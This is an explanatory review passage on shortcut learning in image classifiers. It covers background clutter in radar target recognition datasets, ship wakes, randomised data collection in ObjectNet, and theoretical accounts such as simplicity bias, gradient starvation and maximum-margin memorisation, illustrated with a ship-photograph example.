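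Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much each part of the picture contributed when the whole picture was available. They divided the images into vehicle, radar shadow and clutter, and replaced these regions with noise in every combination. The contribution of the clutter is its Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages how much the score for the correct class rises when the clutter returns. If v is the score with only the listed regions visible, and C, V and H stand for clutter, vehicle and shadow, then

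φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(C,V) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(C,H) − v(H)] + ⅓[v(C,V,H) − v(V,H)].

Across eight networks, clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contribution. The network with the highest clutter share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%.

Grass can look different from one vehicle's images to another's because the height, density and moisture of plants affect the echo. Li and colleagues found that each class had its own typical ratio of vehicle brightness to clutter brightness, and that the pattern was nearly the same in the training and test images. When they randomized this ratio, the networks relied less on clutter, but the largest networks still used clutter, apparently through its texture. The cause is hard to trace from outside the original project because, as Shaya notes, the relevant details of the collection are not public.

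### A dataset built to be more varied

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, set out to replace MSTAR, and among its faults they listed a "pseudo-correlation between target and background". They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil, at four depression angles. Eight people spent six months acquiring the data, and another 16 spent about four months labelling and checking it. The result has 97,375 distinct images. (The published total of 194,324 counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems.)

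The scenes are varied, but not every class appears in every scene. All 40 vehicle types appear in the city, the factory and the sandstone scene, but only 11 appear in the woodland and on bare soil. Liu and colleagues also say they rarely moved the vehicles, because moving them took time and money.

To test whether the variety had removed the shortcut, Shaya trained separate networks on different versions of the images. For the background-only control, Shaya set a square around the vehicle to zero. For the target-only control, Shaya kept the square and blanked everything outside it. The square was the same size for every vehicle in a given test, because a square fitted to each vehicle would have revealed whether it had held a car or a lorry.

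The vehicles in ATRNet-STAR sit off-centre by varying amounts, so the position of the hole might also have helped a network classify them. Shaya therefore trained another network on only the outline of the hole, without the radar image. The contrast adjustment used only the visible pixels, so hiding a bright vehicle did not change the brightness of the ground around it.

| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
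|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Target only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Position of the hole only | – | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The MSTAR background-only images kept only a 16-pixel-wide frame around the edge of a picture 128 pixels across. Cutting a smaller hole gave almost the same score, 74.9%, so the information was spread throughout the grass and did not come only from the ground beside the vehicle. The newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, still contained the shortcut. A classifier shown only the background identified the missing vehicle 25 times as often as guessing would.

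Like the test on ImageNet photographs with the objects erased, this control measures how much information the background contains, not how much a network depends on it. An earlier MSTAR experiment that Shaya cites came closer to measuring dependence. Belloni and colleagues hid the clutter from a network trained on whole images, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Part of that drop may have occurred because the network had never seen an image without clutter. Shaya masked the training images as well as the test images, which limits that problem but doesn't measure how much a network trained on whole images depends on the background.

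The target-only figures probably overstate how well a network can classify from the vehicle alone. Shaya kept a square of 80 by 80 pixels, but the median vehicle in ATRNet-STAR fills a box of 45 by 45, so about two thirds of a typical "target" was ground. A network could have used some of that ground to reach 87.3%.

### Why several scenes were not enough

The vehicle types missing from the woodland and bare-soil scenes explain very little of the 63.3%, because those two scenes supply under 9% of the images. A network that recognised every scene perfectly, then guessed among the vehicle types present in it, would score only about 3%.

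A likelier explanation is that the network learned to recognize particular patches of ground. If a vehicle stays in one place while the drone flies around it, many of its images show the same patch from slightly different directions. The standard test splits the images at random, which puts some of these near-duplicates in the training set and others in the test set. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Shaya tested this. If it is right, balancing the dataset would have required parking every type of vehicle on every patch of ground, and adding more kinds of scene could not have substituted for doing so.

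Liu and colleagues also provide a test in which networks train on sandstone and bare soil scenes and then classify images from city, factory and woodland scenes. Shaya's whole-image network scored 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes but 22.8% on the new scenes. The background-only network fell from 75.6% to 6.9%. The target-only network beat the whole-image network by 8 points on the new scenes, which suggests that the background was now causing the whole-image network to make errors.

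But the target-only network also fell, from 94.7% to 30.8%, so the background outside the square accounts for only a small part of the failure. Ground inside the square may account for more of it. The vehicles themselves also look different in the new scenes. Liu and colleagues show that buildings can hide a vehicle in their radar shadow, and that nearby trees can add their echoes to the vehicle's. Collecting images with more backgrounds would not be enough if the training images contained no partly hidden vehicles.

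Starting from a network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem either. The resulting network scored 4 to 6 points higher than Shaya's main network when given only the background, and it scored 16.8% on whole images of new scenes.

Shaya's study is a single-author preprint that uses two main networks and three training runs for each result. The runs agree closely, and the whole-image score on new scenes falls within the range of 12.9% to 33.6% that Liu and colleagues report for comparable networks. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) also describes radar models as relying on clutter and losing accuracy on unseen backgrounds. The MSTAR result repeats earlier findings by several groups, so the background-only result for ATRNet-STAR most needs replication by a second team.

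### When extra viewing angles help and when they mislead

Adding conditions usually means collecting more images. Shaya used the four depression angles in ATRNet-STAR (15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees) to test the effect of a wider range of angles with the number of images held fixed. For each of the 14 ways to choose one, two or three of the angles, Shaya trained networks on 230 images per class, divided equally among the chosen angles, and tested them on the angles left out.

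Accuracy depended most on the distance between the test angle and the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% when that distance was 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Adding training angles without reducing that distance did not help. When the test angle was 45 degrees, training only on images at 30 degrees gave 71.0% accuracy. Splitting the same number of training images between 30 and 60 degrees gave 71.3%, and splitting them between 15 and 30 degrees gave 63.9%, because half of the images were then further from the test angle.

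An extra angle can still help by bringing the training data closer to the test. Networks trained at 15 degrees got 22.4% at 60 degrees, and moving half of their training images to 45 degrees raised this to 38.6%. A wide range of angles might also help in other ways if there were many more images per angle, but Shaya did not test this. For the fleet, the result suggests that an engineer who can take only a few hundred new photographs should take them in the conditions where the classifier will be used, before photographing unusual weather just to add variety.

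In the next experiment, only some vehicle types appeared at the test angle in training. Ten of the 40 types had all 230 images at one other angle. The remaining 30 had 115 images at that angle and 115 at the test angle. Shaya repeated this with different groups of ten until every type had been in one, then compared accuracy on these groups with that of networks trained without any images at the test angle.

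| Angle of the training images | Test angle | Accuracy when no type had the test angle | Accuracy for the types lacking it when 30 others had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% |
| 15° | 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% |
| 15° | 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% |

The ten types had the same training images in both cases, so the network's accuracy on them fell because of the images added for the other types. In the 60-degree test, the network assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 other types, compared with 75% if it had guessed evenly among all 40. Shaya thinks the network had learned to treat a steep view as a sign of the types it had seen from that angle. It classified 68.6% of the images of those 30 types correctly, so an engineer who tested only those types would have thought it worked fairly well at 60 degrees.

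More variety can therefore create a shortcut if only some classes receive it. Suppose the fleet archive contains no fog, and the engineer adds 100 foggy photographs from a coastguard vessel, all of patrol boats. Fog now predicts "patrol boat" perfectly in the archive, so the classifier may be more likely to mislabel a ferry in fog than if the engineer had added nothing. The experiment covered three pairs of angles and one way of dividing the classes, and the effect was small when the angles were close, so its size in other datasets is uncertain.

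### Vessels with and without wakes

Shaya mentions unpublished work on ships in satellite radar images, in which location and ship size explain much of what the networks learn. A published study examines wakes as a shortcut. A moving vessel's wake may be longer and easier to see than its hull, so a detector (a network that finds objects and draws a box around each) may rely on the wake. It can then miss a vessel at anchor or mistake a streak of foam for a vessel.

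In *Hull First, Wake Second*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled about 10,000 images from three existing maritime collections and added the labels needed to measure this. They marked each vessel's wake as clear, weak or absent, or ambiguous. They also outlined hulls, wakes, patches of water that merely look like wakes, and other confusing water.

They trained eight existing models and their own, HullWake, on these images. The table shows four of the nine. Average precision, again out of 100, here measures how well a model ranks boxes rather than whole images. A false alarm is a vessel reported on wake-like water.

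| Detector | Average precision, all vessels | Average precision, weak or no wake | False alarms on wake-like water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 54.6 | 43.2 | 118 |
| LSKNet | 58.1 | 46.7 | 102 |
| Mask2Former | 58.9 | 48.6 | 90 |
| HullWake | 61.8 | 54.6 | 62 |

Every existing detector did about 10 points worse on vessels with little or no wake than on all vessels. Some of that gap may have other causes, since a vessel without a wake may also be small or moored against a busy shore. The researchers tested the wake's effect more directly by weakening it and measuring how far a detector's confidence fell. The average fall was 0.226 for Faster R-CNN and 0.128 for HullWake.

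HullWake changes both the training labels and the network. It bases the box on the hull alone, processes wake information in a separate branch, and limits how much that branch can alter the detector's confidence. Additional penalties discourage detections based on the wake. Wang and colleagues built it on Faster R-CNN and tested the parts separately, so the effects of the label and network changes can be partly distinguished.

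Adding the wake branch without the new labels or penalties lowered average precision on vessels with little or no wake from 43.2 to 41.9 and raised false alarms from 118 to 137. Using outlines of the wakes to train that branch raised precision to 50.6 and cut false alarms to 76. This was the largest gain from any single part, so the labels seem to have been useful once the network had a branch that could use them. But adding only a penalty that separates hull information from wake information, with no wake outlines, also raised precision, to 49.1. The complete system reached 54.6.

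The study did not give the wake outlines to an otherwise unchanged Faster R-CNN, or add photographs of anchored vessels to test whether balance alone would help. It therefore supports labelling wakes in a test set, where the labels reveal a weakness that the overall score hides, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement an engineer could get by collecting better images. A balanced archive for a detector would need plenty of images of foam, old wakes and breaking waves without ships, as well as images of ships without wakes.

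### Assigning conditions at random

The most systematic way to meet the balance requirement is to choose the conditions at random. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) did this for household objects in *ObjectNet*. They hired people online to photograph things in their own homes, and a phone application randomly assigned one of four kinds of room, 50 object rotations and three camera viewpoints, so a teapot was as likely to be photographed in a bedroom as a pillow was.

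Random assignment also removes the need to photograph every combination. Four rooms, 50 rotations and three viewpoints make 600 combinations, while ObjectNet has about 160 images per class. Each class therefore lacks most combinations, but the missing ones are random, so they should not differ systematically between classes.

The finished dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes. Barbu and colleagues released it only for testing classifiers on images that differ from their training data, and their rules forbid training on it. They tested six ImageNet-trained networks from 2012 to 2018 on the 113 classes that the two datasets share. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own images of those classes. In a preliminary trial, seven human annotators scored around 95%.

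It is harder to tell how much of the drop came from the backgrounds. Barbu and colleagues ranked the four rooms by accuracy within each class, averaged the rankings across classes, and found a gap of 15 points between the best and worst rooms. They expected almost no gap if rooms made no difference, but ranking creates one by itself. Each room has only about 40 images per class, so even if a network was right 30% of the time in every room, random error would typically separate the best from the worst by more than 10 points. The breakdown by room is therefore weak evidence that backgrounds caused the fall in accuracy from ImageNet to ObjectNet, though the fall itself is convincing.

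The researchers made a one-time exception to their rule against training on the images, and used some of them to retrain the last layer of one network. Its accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with eight images per class and to 50% with 64. The earlier layers kept what they had learned from ImageNet, so the experiment does not show how accurate a network trained from the start on randomised photographs would be.

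Even random instructions did not produce perfect balance. The team collected 95,824 photographs and rejected nearly half. Some people photographed a picture on a screen because they did not own the object, and some worked in shared offices where many objects appeared against the same background. Rejecting images can also upset the balance if some classes or positions are rejected more often. People held certain objects more than others, some objects are hard to stand on end, and classes with a typical colour kept that colour in every room.

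### Combinations too rare or costly to photograph

Each ObjectNet photograph took about a minute and a half at an average wage of $10 an hour, or roughly 25 cents each and $24,000 for the whole collection. Radar images cost far more than this, and *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) notes that they also cost considerably more than ordinary optical images. The price limits how often a team can move its vehicles, which may be why the vehicles in ATRNet-STAR can still be identified from the patches of ground in the images.

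Rare combinations take even more work to collect. Only 5% of the ferry photographs in the fleet archive show rough water. If the photographer keeps working in the same way, getting 450 more of these will take about 9,000 ferry photographs. Going out only in bad weather would be faster, unless the ferries stay in port.

Some combinations of object and setting are impractical or impossible to photograph. Barbu and colleagues started with 420 kinds of household object and dropped 107, including beds, which people could not carry into a kitchen, and objects such as golf clubs, which too few people owned. A large ship at full speed always leaves a wake, so nobody can photograph such a ship without a wake.

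The engineer can then give more weight to the few suitable photographs already in the archive, or make the missing ones by editing or simulation. Artificial pictures bring back the problem of uneven variation. Liu and colleagues point out that simulated radar images differ from measured ones in their clutter and speckle. If every ferry in rough water and every patrol boat in calm water were simulated, a network could learn to classify real photographs by the state of the sea and reverse that rule for simulated ones. It would classify the balanced archive almost perfectly but still mistake a real ferry in a storm for a patrol boat. To prevent this, the engineer would have to simulate some of the common combinations as well.

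## Why networks prefer the easier cue, 2017 to 2026

A classifier may rely on the water because the water predicts the label better than the hull does, as in the original fleet archive. But a network could still rely on the water even if added photographs had lowered the water's predictivity to 85%, below the hull's 90%, because training favours cues that are easy to extract.

### Varying predictivity and availability separately

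In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use *availability* to mean whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than its predictivity would justify. They made artificial data in which they could change availability without changing predictivity. Each example started as two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of each number matched the label in a fixed share of examples, which set its predictivity. The researchers then multiplied each number by a chosen factor, spread it over 100 input values in a random pattern, and added the two patterns together. A larger factor made a number easier to extract.

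They trained networks on 3,200 such examples and compared them with the statistically best classifier for the same data. Their measure, shortcut bias, is the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance, because the best classifier also uses the shortcut to some extent.

When both numbers predicted the correct label 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the larger one. A shortcut that predicted the label only 85% of the time still biased the networks if it was 64 times as large as the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased on the same data. Networks with nonlinear units, such as ReLUs, which set negative values to zero, were also more biased than purely linear networks.

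The same thing happened in pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape was a separate cue. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, relied too much on the colour of the shape that covered more pixels, even when it was the less predictive cue.

Hermann and colleagues ran a more realistic test on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and made the background more predictive. Accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on these pictures. In ship photographs the sea often fills more of the frame than the hull, so cropping might reduce a network's reliance on the water even if the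 mix of photographs in the archive stays the same.

### One training step from zero

Logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, shows why the size of an input matters. Let the label y be +1 for a patrol boat and −1 for a ferry. The hull input is +1 or −1 (size 1), and the sea input is +3 or −3 (size 3). The classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get an output f. Its loss on a photograph is log(1 + e^(−yf)).

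With both weights at zero, the classifier gives both classes a probability of 50% for every photograph. One step of gradient descent changes each weight by η/2 times the average of y × input, where η is the step size. For a cue of size a and predictivity p, that average is a(2p − 1), because the cue's sign matches the label's in a share p of the photographs and is opposite in the rest. The new weight multiplies an input of size a, so the cue contributes to the output in proportion to a²(2p − 1).

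| Cue | Size | Predictivity | Size² × (2 × predictivity − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 1 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Sea | 3 | 0.85 | 6.3 |

After one training step, the sea counts almost eight times as much as the hull, because size enters the formula twice and the difference in predictivity barely affects the result.

This calculation describes only early training. If the two cues are independent given the class, then in a logistic regression trained to convergence, each cue's contribution to the score equals its log-odds, which are 2.20 for the hull and 1.73 for the sea. The classifier then follows the hull when the cues disagree, whatever their sizes. In a linear model with these data, size affects only which cue the model learns first.

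Hermann and colleagues proved a similar result for linear networks and a different one for very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In the ReLU case, the trained network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of size and separation. Separation is the distance between a class's average and zero, in standard deviations. If the hull is 90% predictive and the sea 85%, their separations are 1.28 and 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the sea once it is more than about 1.24 times the size of the hull. The proof assumes that examples within a class vary very little, and it gives the direction of the bias but not its strength in a real network.

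### Cues that need a more complicated boundary

The first training step barely changes the weight on some cues that determine the label perfectly. Suppose every ferry is about 40 metres long and every patrol boat is either 20 or 60 metres long. Length determines the class, but no single cut-off separates the two. If the input is length minus 40, the short patrol boats lower its weight and the long ones raise it by the same amount, so the average change is zero.

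Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets from cues of this kind. They measured a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as the cue allows. A plain cut-off needs one piece, and the length cue above needs two. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find the rule with the fewest pieces.

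In one dataset, a simple cue and dozens of complicated ones each determined the label. To find out which cues a trained network used, researchers shuffled a cue's values among the test examples to break its link with the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complicated cues together had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks were able to learn the complicated cues, because they reached 100% accuracy with them when researchers removed the simple cue before training.

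In another dataset, the simple cue was right 95% of the time, while each complicated cue was always right. Six networks scored 94% to 95% on new examples and fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the simple cue. The networks scored 98% or more on the training examples, so they had memorised most of the examples where the simple cue was wrong without learning a rule that covered them.

Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above every photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above every photograph of a truck. Four standard networks used only the digits, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. The shuffling test measures only what affects a network's answer. The hidden layers may still contain information about the truck that the answer doesn't use, as later experiments found on other datasets.

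They also proved the bias for networks with one hidden layer, using one simple cue and one cue like ship length. After a few training steps, the weights on the simple cue were large and the weights on the other had hardly moved, because of the cancellation described in the length example. Their definition of simplicity applies only to data built from such blocks, and nobody can yet count the pieces in "rough water" or "the shape of a hull". Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the field lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature, and supplied one for networks with a single hidden layer.

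### How an easy cue starves the others

After a network learns an easy cue, it often fails to learn a harder one, because learning the first removes much of the pressure to learn another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that features common within a class slowed the learning of rarer ones, and named this effect *gradient starvation*.

In logistic regression, each photograph changes the weights in proportion to its error, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. At the start, the error is 0.5 for every photograph. Once the classifier has learned that the water indicates the correct label 85% of the time, the error is 0.15 for photographs where the water is right and 0.85 for the others. The average error is then 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.255. If the hull is equally clear in both kinds of photograph, the average update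 to the hull's weight is about half what it was at the start.

| Predictivity of the water | Average remaining error | Pull toward the hull, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.255 | 51% |
| 95% | 0.095 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.020 | 4% |
| 100% | approaches 0 | approaches 0 |

When the water predicts the correct label in 85% of images, the training signal for learning the hull is weaker, but the classifier still learns it eventually. When the water is always right, almost none of that signal is left. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, compare this with a chess book that marks the best move in every diagram with a red arrow. A network can fit the whole book by learning the arrows, which leaves almost no signal for learning chess.

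Researchers demonstrated networks' preference for the easier cue with points from two interlocking crescents. When the crescents overlapped slightly from left to right, a network drew a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard settings meant to prevent overfitting made no difference.

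Pezeshki and colleagues also defined starvation formally. They treated a wide network as a linear function of its weights and split what it learns into separate features, each with a strength. One feature starves another if increasing its strength lowers the trained network's response to the other. They proved that this happens for two features when training links them and one is stronger. As Hermann and colleagues point out, this "strength" combines predictivity and availability, so the theorem does not separate the two causes of a shortcut.

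Their remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on large outputs to the loss. This stops an easy cue from pushing the remaining error close to zero, which leaves some gradient for other cues. They tested it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Since the photographs were the same, the original loss function must have caused part of the failure.

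The method also raised accuracy on Arjovsky and colleagues' red and green digits from 23.7% to 68.4%. That result is weaker evidence for starvation, because colour predicts those labels better than shape does. The network trained with the penalty still learned the colour, but with less confidence, so the shape could outweigh it. The researchers acknowledge that they used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty for this task.

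### Memorising the exceptions

If the water predicts the correct label in 95% of the photographs, gradient starvation leaves large errors on the other 5%. A network could reduce these errors by learning to recognise the hull or by memorising the exceptions one at a time. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues explain why training often leads to memorisation.

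In one experiment, a linear model could use a core feature that always predicted the label or a larger shortcut that usually did. The model used the shortcut for the examples that fitted it and memorised the rest. Its training loss was about 10⁻⁹, so training had not stopped too early. When the shortcut no longer correlated with the label, the model's accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing.

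The cause is that, once a model classifies every training example correctly, making all the weights larger still lowers the cross-entropy loss, so the weights keep growing. Their relative sizes approach those of the *maximum-margin* solution, the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct class.

Suppose the hulls in the original fleet archive are now always legible, with size 1, and the water again has size 3. Each photograph also has unique details, such as the positions of clouds and gulls, with a combined size of 20. The penalty for a solution is the sum of its squared weights.

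Using the hull alone requires a weight of 1, which gives a penalty of 1. The solution with the lowest penalty, 0.36, takes 0.55 of the score from the water, 0.36 from the hull, and the rest from memorised details unique to each training photograph. A new photograph lacks those details, so when hull and water disagree, the water outweighs the hull by 0.55 to 0.36. The classifier then misclassifies the photograph, even though the hull always indicates the correct class.

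The water is an easy cue to use because it is large and fits 950 photographs at once. Memorising the exceptions is also easy because there are only 50. If the 950 usual photographs stayed the same, the hull would outweigh the water once the archive held 80 exceptions. If the details unique to each photograph had size 40, memorising would be easier, and the hull would outweigh the water only once there were 243 exceptions.

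Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call this imbalance a *geometric skew*. They compare two sets of weights that don't use the shortcut: the smallest that fit the exceptions without misclassifying the rest of the data, and the smallest that fit the whole dataset. In the fleet calculation, these weights have lengths of about 0.33 and 0.85. The maximum-margin classifier relies heavily on the shortcut when the ratio of the first length to the second is close to 0, and very little when it is close to 1.

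They distinguish this from a *statistical skew*, which affects how fast training approaches its final solution. For example, an archive might contain only four different photographs, one per group, copied until the groups match the fleet's proportions. The copies don't change the maximum-margin solution, which here uses only the hull, but they do change the gradient, so the classifier learns to use the water first. The water's contribution to the score then levels off at about 1.5, while the hull's grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the water's share shrinks very slowly.

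As Pezeshki and colleagues note, training maximises the margin in the space of the network's hidden features. The margin there can be large even when the margin in the input is small, so that a slight change to the picture alters the answer. An explanation based on maximum margins is therefore compatible with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks learn boundaries that pass close to the data in the input.

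### Why results for linear models seem to disagree

Hermann and colleagues found little or no shortcut bias in linear networks, but Puli and colleagues found a strong one. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) helps explain the difference using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a table that records, for every pair of photographs, how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In a very wide network, this table stays almost constant during training.

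Each eigenvector of the table is a pattern of outputs over all the photographs, such as "high in rough water, low in calm water". The network learns each pattern at a single speed, set by its eigenvalue. With squared error as the loss, the remaining error on a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ the eigenvalue and t the training time. If the water pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of the hull pattern, then by the time the network has removed 99% of its error on the water pattern, it has removed only 37% of its error on the hull pattern.

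Lim and colleagues proved that, for linear networks and clustered data, patterns linked to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. In a biased dataset, the largest clusters are the groups that fit the shortcut, so the network learns the shortcut first. They also found that the shortcut's advantage can remain after training if the examples within each cluster vary.

In the simplest case, the cluster centres lie at right angles. A cluster with a share π of the data, centred at distance 1 from the origin, scores π / (v + π) at its centre, where v is the average variance within clusters. The intended score is 1. With a variance of 0.1, a group with 47.5% of the photographs scores 0.83 and a group with 2.5% scores 0.20. With a variance of 0.001, the scores are 0.998 and 0.96, so group size hardly matters. Hermann and colleagues' proof assumed very small variance, which Lim and colleagues consider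 risky because real photographs vary a good deal.

| Setting for a linear model | Data | Stage of training | Does it favour the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | Both cues sometimes wrong | Start | Yes, if the shortcut is larger |
| Hermann and colleagues | Both cues sometimes wrong, no private details to memorise | End | Little or not at all |
| Puli and colleagues | Core feature always right, exceptions can be memorised | End, cross-entropy | Yes |
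| Lim and colleagues | Unequal groups with variation inside them | End, squared error | Yes |

These results are compatible because a linear model learns a large cue first, and whether it later stops relying on that cue depends on whether it can memorise the exceptions, how much the groups vary, and which loss it is trained with. Photographs usually contain enough detail for a model to memorise the exceptions.

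Lim and colleagues also argue that margins are not the only cause of shortcuts. They show that if the penalty in spectral decoupling is very strong, a linear network trained with cross-entropy ends up with the same boundary as one trained with squared error. That boundary still favours the larger groups. The proof shows a limit to what controlling the margin can achieve, but it doesn't contradict the gains that Pezeshki and colleagues measured, because they used a moderate penalty.

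Their evidence from real photographs is less convincing. In Waterbirds and CelebA, a ResNet-18's leading patterns matched "shortcut labels" better than they matched the correct labels. But the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the trained network's predictions, so some agreement was already likely. In a cleaner experiment, they added patches ranging from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels to images of digits, and larger patches matched the leading patterns better.

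### A single pixel

A shortcut can be as small as one pixel. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) wanted to stop people from training networks on photographs without permission. For each class in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they chose one pixel position and one colour, and set that pixel to that colour in every training image of the class.

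A ResNet-18 trained on the original images classified 94.0% of the unmodified test images correctly. Another, trained on images with one pixel changed to indicate the class, classified 15.6% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The changed pixel covered less than 0.1% of each image and left the object intact. A network trained on the original images still classified 99.5% of the modified ones correctly. When the researchers moved the changed pixels to other images, the network trained on modified images gave the class indicated by the pixel 72% of the time.

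The pixel predicted the label perfectly, so the training data had no exceptions to memorise. Wu and colleagues also chose each position and colour to differ as much and as consistently as possible from the original images. Availability therefore depends on contrast and consistency as well as area. In a ship archive, a faulty pixel in the one camera used for patrol boats could have a similar effect, and people looking through the photographs would probably miss it.

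### Shading that hides the texture

Researchers planted the shortcut in the pixel experiment, but Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found networks using a worse cue in ordinary datasets. They studied tasks where the class depends on fine patterns, including tissue under a microscope, fabrics and types of ground. A mathematical transform splits an image into components ranging from low frequencies, which are gradual changes across the whole picture such as shading, to high frequencies, which are fine detail.

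Most of the networks' accuracy came from a few of the lowest frequencies. When the researchers removed these from the training and test images, accuracy on same-distribution tests rose by up to 10%. A ResNet-50's accuracy on colon tissue rose from 84% to 88%. Removing information cannot help a classifier that already makes the best use of everything in the image, so the original networks must have been using the images badly. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial data, where an easy cue reduced accuracy even on familiar examples.

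Gains were larger on test images that differed from the training images. Artificial fog mainly changes the low frequencies, and removing these raised accuracy on foggy images by up to 40%. Shrinking the images increased reliance on low frequencies because it discards fine detail. On ground types, the lowest frequency accounted for 28% of accuracy at 224 × 224 pixels and 47% at 56 × 56. This is a reason to keep the resolution high when the core feature is small, such as a ship's rigging.

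The effect depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, removing low frequencies raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, and on satellite images and galaxies it lowered same-distribution accuracy by about 1%. Şirin and colleagues chose the number of frequencies to remove that gave the best accuracy, which may slightly inflate the gains, although results on separate test images were similar.

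*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes an earlier experiment by Jo and Bengio in which filtering the frequencies of the training images sharply reduced a network's accuracy on the test images. Jo and Bengio concluded that convolutional networks depend too much on surface statistics.

### When a network drops a shortcut

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, try to predict when a network trained with *weight decay* will abandon a shortcut. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In their theory, solutions based on shortcuts have larger weights than solutions based on core features, so weight decay gradually moves the network from the shortcut to the core features. The predicted delay is proportional to log(V₁/V₂) / (ηλ), where V₁ and V₂ are the squared lengths of the weights in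 the two solutions, η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay.

The theory has serious problems. Its definition requires the shortcut solution to have the larger weights, but a later argument in the same paper depends on it having the smaller ones. In the margin account, a network learns a shortcut because doing so takes smaller weights. Wu and colleagues likewise found that a network trained on the one-pixel images moved less far from its starting weights.

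The experiments also give the theory little support. On CIFAR-10 images with coloured borders, the delay did not follow the formula. Weak decay should have preserved the shortcut and intermediate decay should have removed it, but accuracy on images without borders was 58% to 69% with weak decay and 55% to 58% with intermediate decay. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 10% at every setting.

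One of their measurements is useful without the theory. They varied how often the border colour matched the class and tested the networks on images without borders.

| How often the border matched the class | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

Most of the damage came between 95% and 100%, where the last exceptions disappeared.

### What the explanations predict for a dataset

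If the network prefers the water only because it is the better predictor, making the sea smaller in the picture would not make the network rely more on the hull. Under all the other explanations, cropping or blurring the sea would help. They differ on the effect of changing the number of photographs. The table compares the first training step with the maximum-margin solution, assuming that the hull is always legible.

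| Change to the original archive | Effect on the first training step | Effect on the maximum-margin solution |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the size of the water cue | The water's pull falls to a quarter | The hull outweighs the water |
| Add 30 new exceptions | The water's pull falls slightly | The hull outweighs the water |
| Copy the exceptions until the groups are equal | The water loses its pull | None |
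| Collect 1,000 more photographs in the same proportions | None | The hull outweighs the water |

The explanations differ in the last two rows. Adding copies of photographs balances the gradient, but a network that has memorised a photograph has also memorised its copies. Adding new photographs in the old proportions leaves the average gradient unchanged but gives the network more exceptions to memorise. Lim and colleagues' analysis agrees with the first-training-step explanation in both rows because it depends on each group's share of the data, not on the number of different photographs.

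An engineer can test this before collecting new photographs by training one network on half of the archive and another on all of it, with the same proportions in each. The engineer then compares the two networks' accuracy on held-out photographs from the minority groups. If the larger archive helps the minority groups much more than the others, memorising is probably part of the problem, and new photographs should help more than copies. Otherwise, reducing the size or contrast of the sea may be a better use of the budget.

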